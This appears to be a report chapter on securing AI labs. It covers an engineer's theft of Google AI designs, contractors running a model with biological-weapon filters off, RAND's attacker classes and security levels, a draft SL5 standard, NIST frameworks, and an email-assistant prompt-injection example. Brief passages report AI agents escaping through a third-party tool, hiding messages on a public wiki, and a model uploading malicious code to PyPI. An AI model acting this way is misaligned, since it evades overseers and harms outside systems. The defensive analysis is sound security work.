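Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied files to a personal account on Google's cloud service from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He took methods and designs rather than a finished model. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors said at trial that he took more than 500 files, while a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000.

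About a month after the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's startup, which cited experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's ID card at Google to make him appear to be at work while he was promoting his company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

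Ding copied secrets for almost a year and still worked at Google seven months after his last upload. Uploading to Google's own cloud may have helped him, since a transfer there from Google's network is probably less conspicuous than one to an unfamiliar server abroad.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him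 to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

After the ruling, the case no longer supports the claim that a Chinese government operation reached Google's AI secrets, though it doesn't rule one out. It does show that one employee with commercial ambitions could take them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is right, it reflects badly on Google's defences at the time, because a trained spy would have been harder to catch than Ding.

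### Contractors and suppliers

AI companies also give access to people they do not employ. Anthropic uses outside firms whose workers rate and test its models. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August, says the contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

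The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights, reached customers' data or entered the company's core networks.

The contractors got much of what someone stealing the weights would want, because they could query a powerful model with one of its main safeguards missing. But Anthropic could revoke their access, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

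The same report disclosed a larger gap in the systems that contractors use, where the biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that supplied these workers did not screen them well enough to stop even low-skilled attackers, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

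The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. When Anthropic found the problem, it had a model search the raw transcripts. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, but little can be inferred from it about other gaps. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

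Several of the 2026 attacks went through outside software or vendors. Hacktron entered through Discourse, which relied on outdated third-party image software. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in a third-party tool for installing software. The key at Anthropic went astray among its vendors' staff. Pedhapati told CBS News that an attacker does not need a flaw in OpenAI's own code and can "go one step down". A company that checked only its own code and employees would have missed all of these routes.

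In a supply-chain compromise, strictly defined, the attacker tampers with a product before the victim installs it. One of the three incidents in Anthropic's tests was an unintended example. A Claude model that had been told it was in a closed exercise wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package before it was removed. AI developers use Python heavily, so a deliberate attacker could target them this way.

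### Has anyone stolen model weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, and that still holds. Hacktron got no further than OpenAI's code, Ding took designs, and Anthropic's contractors could only use a model. In September 2026, CBS News still described weight theft as something researchers feared might happen. Rivals have also run distillation campaigns, but these do not involve taking the weights.

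How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *t* be the probability that someone has stolen a leading model's weights, as judged before looking at the record, and *d* the probability that such a theft would be publicly known by now. If nobody has reported one, the revised probability is

*t*(1 − *d*) / [*t*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *t*)]

Suppose *t* is 20%. If nine in ten thefts would have become public, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 2%. If three in ten would have, it lowers the estimate only to about 15%. The share that would have become public, *d*, is unknown, but how the known cases came to light suggests it is not close to one.

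### How cases become public

OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion in April of that year. The public found out in July 2024, because anonymous sources spoke to The New York Times. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet were that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. By that standard, a company could lose much of its know-how without telling anyone outside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, objected that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily.

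The record of known attacks leans towards attackers who are conspicuous, careless or honest. Hacktron reported its own break-in, Anthropic learned about the stolen key from an outsider, and OpenAI's agents were so active that they caused an outage. An intelligence service would avoid exposing itself in any of these ways, and a victim that did discover it might keep the matter secret to watch the intruder or protect an investigation.

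Bug bounty cases also don't show how often attempts fail. Hacktron's success proves that a small team could reach OpenAI's code in July 2026, but nobody has published how many other teams tried and failed, so the case gives no estimate of *p* for a typical attempt. It may also understate what a real attacker could have done, because the researchers stopped as soon as they had proof. OpenAI might or might not have noticed them if they had gone on to download the code.

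OpenAI's systems appear to have had flaws beyond those Hacktron used. ABC Color reports that after this case and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, assigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to defence. In their review, the engineers found and fixed several serious problems. This should make OpenAI's systems harder to attack, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone exploited the problems before they were fixed.

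Companies also decide how much to reveal and when. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the 23-page account that Hugging Face, the victim, published in late July with the short list of points from OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack. OpenAI published a full technical report a month later. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that, according to independent researchers called the Nightingale collective, OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board.

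Anthropic's August report disclosed the contractor case about four months after the company dealt with it, and redacted another incident entirely. Anthropic had one of its own models review the draft, and the review criticised the redaction, arguing that the company could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticism fair but left the incident out.

The number of published incidents is a bad way to compare companies, because a developer that searches 141,006 test runs and publishes three embarrassing results will look worse than one that never searched. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. Those rivals may have had fewer failures, looked less carefully, or chosen to disclose less.

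## Attacker capability and security levels

A better way to compare AI companies is to ask which attackers each could probably stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a scale for this. It sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attacks of the same-numbered capacity. The scale covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage or poisoned training data.

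### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget (up to) | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: lone professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far less money and skill | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
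| OC4: ordinary state operations | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | State infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, not organisations, so the same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

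The budgets cover what an attacker spends on one operation. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has such a flaw can use it again for much less. For states, the cost of trying (*c* in the earlier inequality) is therefore lower than the market price of their tools suggests.

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, was an OC3 insider. The Hacktron team that reached OpenAI's private code had three people and took two months, which is more than OC2 allows but far short of OC3's ten people and $1 million. AI probably lets a team of a given size do more than it could when RAND defined these classes.

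### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. It found real cases of the vast majority. It included a few others because experts said states secretly use them or thought they were likely to become practical soon.

Experts then scored how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed using each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table shows one vector from each category.

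| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Exploiting flaws in the access software | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
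| AI-specific attacks (5) | Tampering with machine-learning software that the company installs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reading signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access (7) | Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Going through a vendor that holds information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

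The first row shows each attacker's chance of finding a zero-day and using it to get closer to the weights. The chance is at most 20% for an amateur, 20–40% for a lone professional, 60–80% for a crime syndicate, and more than 80% for a state.

These are the chances for one operation, and a well-known company faces many. If ten lone professionals try independently, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The true figure would be lower, because the attackers would be searching much the same software and might all fail for the same reason.

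RAND's scores estimate an attacker's chance of getting closer to the weights, not of stealing them. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 defences. Each additional step a theft requires cuts a weak attacker's chance of success by a larger proportion than a strong attacker's. If a theft takes three steps, an attacker with a 70% chance at each step completes all three 34% of the time, while one with a 30% chance does so 3% of the time.

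Nine attack vectors score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for states. (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table lists nine.) They include getting a spy hired, staging an armed break-in and reading signals that leak from equipment. A company that plans only for criminals has little reason to guard against them.

### What each security level adds

RAND (2024) generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which the matching attacker scores above 1. Defences against individual zero-days therefore start at SL2, and those against planted job candidates at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts. Each level includes all the defences from the levels below it.

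SL1 is ordinary good practice. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, the company updates its software fairly often, and only some people can open sensitive files. At this level, RAND advises companies to buy established security products, because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers and tracks every copy on its network. It guards its data centres, pays for outside security reviews and runs a bug bounty programme. These measures should stop most lone professional attackers, but they are not meant to stop insiders, who are one of the biggest risks at this level.

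SL3 is meant to defend against crime syndicates and insiders. The company must assume that an attacker already has undetected access. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also sets decoys to catch intruders and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems with full knowledge of their design.

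SL4 is meant to defend against ordinary state operations. The company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The company also uses confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor even from the people who run the machine. It vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity and gives its security team the power to refuse compromises.

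At SL5, the company stores all weights on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use. It supervises everyone who enters the site, and nearly all hardware and software comes from the company or an extremely reliable supplier. Engineers may not connect an outside device to repair a critical system on the isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

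The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer let 30% of attacks through, two layers would let through 9%, four 0.8%, and eight less than 0.01%. This calculation fails if one administrator can switch off several layers, because those layers are then not independent.

Even SL4 protection at the data centre does little good if a researcher's laptop still holds a forgotten copy of the weights.

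### Why know-how is harder to protect than a file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) extended the scale to the unpublished methods behind strong models. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

The size of model weights helps protect them from theft, but size does little to protect methods. If hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, a 2.8-terabyte model, the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, would take about 324 days to copy out. A one-megabyte design document would take ten seconds, and an employee who remembers the main idea could pass it on without using the network.

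Many people also need to know a method to use it, and RAND notes that some of the most important ideas are among the easiest to pass on. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea in most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

RAND identified 44 attack vectors for know-how, six of them new:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
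- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model gathers secrets and leaks them.

The total is not the original 38 plus these six, because RAND also dropped some routes, such as distillation, and added others, such as leaks through AI coding assistants. An assistant that can read all of a company's code might reveal one team's secrets to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see them.

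The 20 participating experts were most worried about intelligence gathering through people, including employees who let something slip. They also thought even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff. These routes depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the security levels for model weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At ISL1 the company mostly adds basic tools for detecting intruders. At ISL2 teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, document labels, software that looks for unusual staff behaviour, and a ban on using personal devices for AI research.

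At ISL4 the company separates compartments cryptographically, so an administrator in one cannot read files in another. It also restricts foreign travel and plants false information to trace leaks. At ISL5 nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, staff can no longer work remotely on protected methods, and some may have to live on site.

These rules could damage the research they protect, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. A company can choose different levels for different assets. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

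### A draft standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 but did not write detailed requirements for it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt in March with *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and covers only measures that take years to prepare.

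The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, meaning about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It aims to protect research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as weights. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so cutting the model off from the internet would cost less than it would for a public chatbot.

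The company develops and runs its protected models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, separate "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclaves, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively there. AI models can still run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

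A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in the enclave even if every other defence fails. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. The limit could rule out training one model across several data centres, because the sites would normally exchange huge amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work if people carried updates between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

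Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, and checks range from basic screening to interviews with the employee and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the model weights. The buildings follow US intelligence rules for rooms that hold classified information, including double-door entrances, radio shielding and almost no windows.

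AI chips must be able to prove their identity and show that they are running approved code. They must also encrypt data sent between chips, resist physical tampering and keep their memory hidden from the computer that hosts them. Thiergart and colleagues found that current products fall short of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's main processor for some of this protection, and chipmakers do not claim that their commercial designs can withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies need to ask for them while chipmakers are still designing the hardware.

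Thiergart and colleagues leave three main questions open:

1. Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
2. Can anyone reliably detect training data or other material that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model?
3. Can encryption protect long-distance links between sites against a leading state?

The second question may be the hardest. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but acknowledges that even the best screening available cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. A company could therefore build the network, rooms and chips and still let in poisoned data. The draft also treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specifically for them.

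### Where the laboratories stand

According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices. She told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

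According to Protothema, OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. It also disputed how the assessments had been described. Anthropic said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

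That objection to the exact rating is fair, because an outsider can't easily count the people with access to weights or check whether two layers of defence are independent. The rating could be too high or too low.

Anthropic's own statements still suggest that it is below SL4. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The company treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Since SL3 should stop insiders, their exclusion also somewhat supports the claim that Anthropic is not fully at SL3. Anthropic said in the same report that no leading developer met the necessary standard. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, because its rating depends mainly on Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

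OpenAI and Anthropic were already trying to improve their security. OpenAI moved engineers to defence after the July attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, before the incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its older access controls.

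About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. It also improved its ability to detect unexpected activity on its machines.

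These changes resemble SL3 measures, particularly the cut in access. They are harder to assess as a whole because Anthropic did not publish how many accounts still had access or which exceptions it allowed to the block on outgoing traffic. The company also acknowledges that the effort missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the July incidents happened.

### Expert judgement instead of break-in rates

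The levels are based on experts' opinions, not on measurements of how often attackers break in. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked for leading AI companies. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND chose scores near the centre of their opinions. They largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

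RAND checked the experts' opinions against known attacks. If an expert said that a class of attacker could not use an attack route, but such attackers had used it, RAND ignored the claim. Known cases can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

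Nobody can realistically measure how often attacks by leading states succeed. To be 95% confident that a type of attack works less than 5% of the time, a tester would need to see about 59 attempts in a row fail, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. No company will be able to observe 59 OC5 operations against its systems.

Weaker attackers are much easier to study. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that a full AI attempt on a simulated network costs about £65, so 59 attempts would cost less than £4,000. A company could test its SL1 and SL2 defences this way and publish the results, although simulated networks leave out bribery, burglary and other attacks that do not go through a computer.

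The scores also date from 2024, before AI could do so much of an attacker's work. RAND warned that some could change very quickly, including those for social engineering and all the AI-specific routes. RAND gave both crime syndicates and ordinary state operations only a 20–40% chance of succeeding through distillation. Rivals have since distilled American models on a large scale, though imperfectly.

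The levels are therefore more reliable as a checklist than as a forecast. An inspector can check whether a company has a hardware limit on outgoing data, but estimating how much the limit reduces the risk takes judgement, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about it. "At SL3" is best read as a description of which defences a company has, not as a probability that it will resist a crime syndicate.

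### Is defence against top states hopeless?

Some people doubt that any company can protect its models from a determined state, or think that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. There is good evidence for the first view. RAND notes that even US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and accepts that off-the-shelf products and standard practice are not enough.

Brundage accepts much of this. He agrees that requiring security clearances for all staff would not work, because many of the most important researchers are not US citizens. But he thinks protecting the weights of the most capable models is realistic, even if some methods leak.

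In his sketch of what success would look like, model weights leave a data centre only if several people approve the transfer. Hardware and software at both ends of each cable let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit. Customers and researchers can still send questions and get answers. A company can set stricter rules for dangerous models and looser ones for ordinary models, so most products don't have to slow down.

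Brundage also argues that companies do not have to bear the whole cost. Governments and philanthropists could pay for shared software designs and for tests of confidential computing, which was not ready for full-sized models when he wrote. The first company to solve a problem could make the solution cheaper for the others.

He compares weights to nuclear weapons, which states have kept both secure and ready for use. The comparison supports his view that protecting weights is easier than protecting know-how. Nobody is known to have stolen an American warhead, but Soviet spies obtained the design of the first plutonium bomb while the United States was still building it. Weights are harder to guard than warheads in one respect, because a thief only has to copy them.

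The biggest weakness in Brundage's reply is that it leaves methods exposed, and RAND thinks some methods may be strategically more valuable than any single model. Protecting only the weights would therefore do more to stop a group that cannot train a leading model than to stop China.

Serving customers would also be difficult under the task force's draft, which keeps the best models on an isolated network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes an SL5 data centre that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be a serious burden for a company that updates its products every few weeks.

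In 2026, Anthropic paused most new product features for months to improve its security, and still released leading models that year. This is some evidence against the claim that companies cannot slow down without falling behind. But the effort was temporary and aimed for SL3 or a little beyond. SL4 and SL5 would restrict how researchers work every day, for as long as the models needed protection.

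Companies can also gain a lot without stopping every attack. If a leading state can run 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, a company that reaches SL4 forces the state to use one of its few OC5 operations. Some states would decide the weights were worth using one, while others would pick an easier target or wait for a free model.

The schedule may be a bigger problem than the technology. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. Secure buildings and redesigned chips take years, so a company that doesn't start on them until it has an automated researcher will have to run it without SL5 protection or leave it unused until the work is finished.

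## Applying existing cybersecurity frameworks to AI

A company that is years away from SL5 still has to protect its systems today, and its security staff probably already use a general cybersecurity framework. A framework is a structured list of what an organisation should achieve, do or watch for to protect its computers and data. With a framework, a company doesn't have to write the whole list itself, and it shares a vocabulary with customers, suppliers and auditors. The main frameworks took shape before companies let language models read their email, so they suit some parts of an AI platform better than others.

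### Outcomes, controls and techniques

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which companies use voluntarily. It lists 106 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that users, services and hardware prove who or what they are before they get access. Each organisation chooses how to achieve the outcomes, so businesses as different as a bakery and a bank can use the CSF.

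SP 800-53, also from NIST, is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls (specific safeguards) and refinements, grouped into 20 families. For example, control IA-2 requires a unique identity for each user, and its refinements add a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key.

ATT&CK, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques that real attackers have used, such as guessing passwords or logging in with stolen ones, and lists measures against each. MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems, including tampering with training data and copying a model by querying it.

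A security team can use these frameworks together. At the example company, the team might learn from ATLAS that attackers plant altered models in public libraries. It would then pick SP 800-53 controls for checking suppliers and files, and use the CSF to show managers which outcomes the company had achieved.

None of these documents specifies which attackers a defence should stop. A password plus a code on a phone achieves the CSF's outcome for proof of identity, and so does a hardware key that works only inside a guarded room. SP 800-53 comes with ready-made sets of controls, but these depend on how much harm a failure would cause (low, moderate or high), not on who is attacking. A company could therefore achieve every outcome in the CSF and still be an easy target for a state. It first has to decide which attackers to defend against, for example with RAND's scale, and then how strict each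 control must be.

### NIST's draft profile for AI

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the CSF's subcategories and notes what AI changes about each. The draft is a "community profile", NIST's term for a version of the CSF for organisations with shared interests. Manufacturers, financial firms and telecoms companies already have their own.

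The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers an organisation's own AI systems and their data and suppliers. "Defend" covers the use of AI for security work, such as sorting through alerts. "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing fake emails or find software flaws. The example company needs all three, because it has to secure its email assistant, might use a model to read its logs, as Hugging Face did, and should expect attackers who work the way Hacktron did.

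Each subcategory gets a priority rating for each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational. Megas and colleagues stress that foundational does not mean low, and that the ratings do not reflect how difficult the work is. They call the prioritisation subjective because it draws on observations in the field and expert opinion, and they expect organisations to adjust the ratings. For example, a process for handling reports of newly found flaws is foundational under Secure and Defend but high priority under Thwart, because attackers with AI can exploit a flaw quickly and on a large scale.

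The entry on access permissions (PR.AA-05) is a high priority under Secure. Because AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, Megas and colleagues want them to have separate permissions and policies from people and other software. An agent should get only the permissions its role requires (least privilege). They add under Defend that someone should periodically review an agent's privileges, as a company would an administrator's.

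Another high-priority entry (ID.AM-03) concerns maps of network traffic. Megas and colleagues suggest sorting traffic by whether it comes from staff, ordinary automated jobs, internal AI tools, or outside the company. They concede that it is hard to tell people from bots in outside traffic. They also recommend tracking traffic to and from the sources of a company's models and datasets, since an attacker may tamper with those.

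The entry on data inventories (ID.AM-07) covers more than most companies record, including where each dataset came from and its conditions of use. It also covers changes that training software makes to the data in memory, which may never appear in a stored file. An unexplained change to a dataset could be a sign of poisoning, but staff can notice it only if they know what the data looked like before.

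### A new name and a long list of comments

The December 2025 text is still a preliminary draft. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026, but in mid-November the status on its project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, was still "Reviewing Comments".

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "AI", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order defines SI as the same technologies that US law calls AI, so the new name does not widen the profile's scope. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, and the draft is still called the Cyber AI Profile.

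NIST discussed the draft at a workshop on 14 January 2026. The workshop and public comment period produced more than 1,400 comments. Participants supported the project and wanted more examples involving AI agents, which they thought might need special treatment in all three focus areas. They said AI systems were hard to test and people still needed to oversee AI used for security. Some suggested cryptographic signatures and an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a system, to make suppliers easier to check. Who should be accountable for the results remained an open question.

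Some of the requests conflict. Participants asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them useless, but also asked for use cases and practical resources, especially for small organisations. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes. In April and May, NIST held three more working sessions, on the profile's contents, technical detail and usability.

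The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, two industry groups, also support the profile. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, part of the profile's appeal is that it builds on the CSF, which many organisations have already adopted. That is a good practical reason to start from the CSF, but wide adoption doesn't mean it covers everything an AI system needs.

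### Control overlays and the UK code

NIST's answer to the demand for practical detail is a series of overlays on SP 800-53. An overlay selects controls from the general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* records the change of name on 20 October 2026 and lists five proposed use cases:

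- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers.

The example company would need at least the developer overlay, to protect its weights and training data, and the single-agent overlay, to protect its email assistant. NIST (2025) describes the developer overlay as a way to connect SP 800-53 with its existing guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models. A company could then add AI to its current security programme without setting up a second one.

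Progress has been slow. The NIST project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which scores or forecasts, such as a bank's model that estimates whether a borrower will repay. It has little guidance for a company whose main worry is an agent with access to customers' mailboxes. For now, such a company can take outcomes from the draft profile but has to choose and adapt most of the controls itself. The SL5 Task Force's draft overlay helps only companies that want to stop attacks by the most capable states.

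The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) instead arranges its 13 principles by stage of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. This brings out some duties that are easy to miss in the CSF. The last principle, for example, covers the disposal of data and models, which would apply to old weights that a company no longer sells but a thief could still run. Under the code, developers should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code later in 2025.

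### The email assistant under the six functions

In one attack, an email with hidden instructions gets the example company's assistant to forward a customer's contracts to an outsider. For this attack, the table gives one control for each CSF function, with a related control from SP 800-53.

| Function | Control at the example company | Related SP 800-53 control |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A senior manager approves a written rule that the assistant may not send files to a new address without the customer's consent | PM-9, risk management strategy |
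| Identify | An inventory lists every agent, model version, access key and connected mailbox | CM-8, system component inventory |
| Protect | Each customer's assistant has its own short-lived credential, which opens only that customer's mailbox | AC-6, least privilege |
| Detect | Software alerts staff when an assistant tries to send files to an unfamiliar address | SI-4, system monitoring |
| Respond | A switch puts one assistant, or all of them, into read-only mode | IR-4, incident handling |
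| Recover | Staff restore a tested model version and its settings from a protected backup | CP-9, system backup |

The rule under Govern works only if something other than the model enforces it. If the rule exists only in the model's instructions, a deceptive email might persuade the model to ignore it. Mail software that blocks the message until the customer clicks "approve" prevents the contracts from being sent without approval, even if the model has been persuaded. The customer also has to read each request before clicking, so the company should ask for approval only in the cases that matter.

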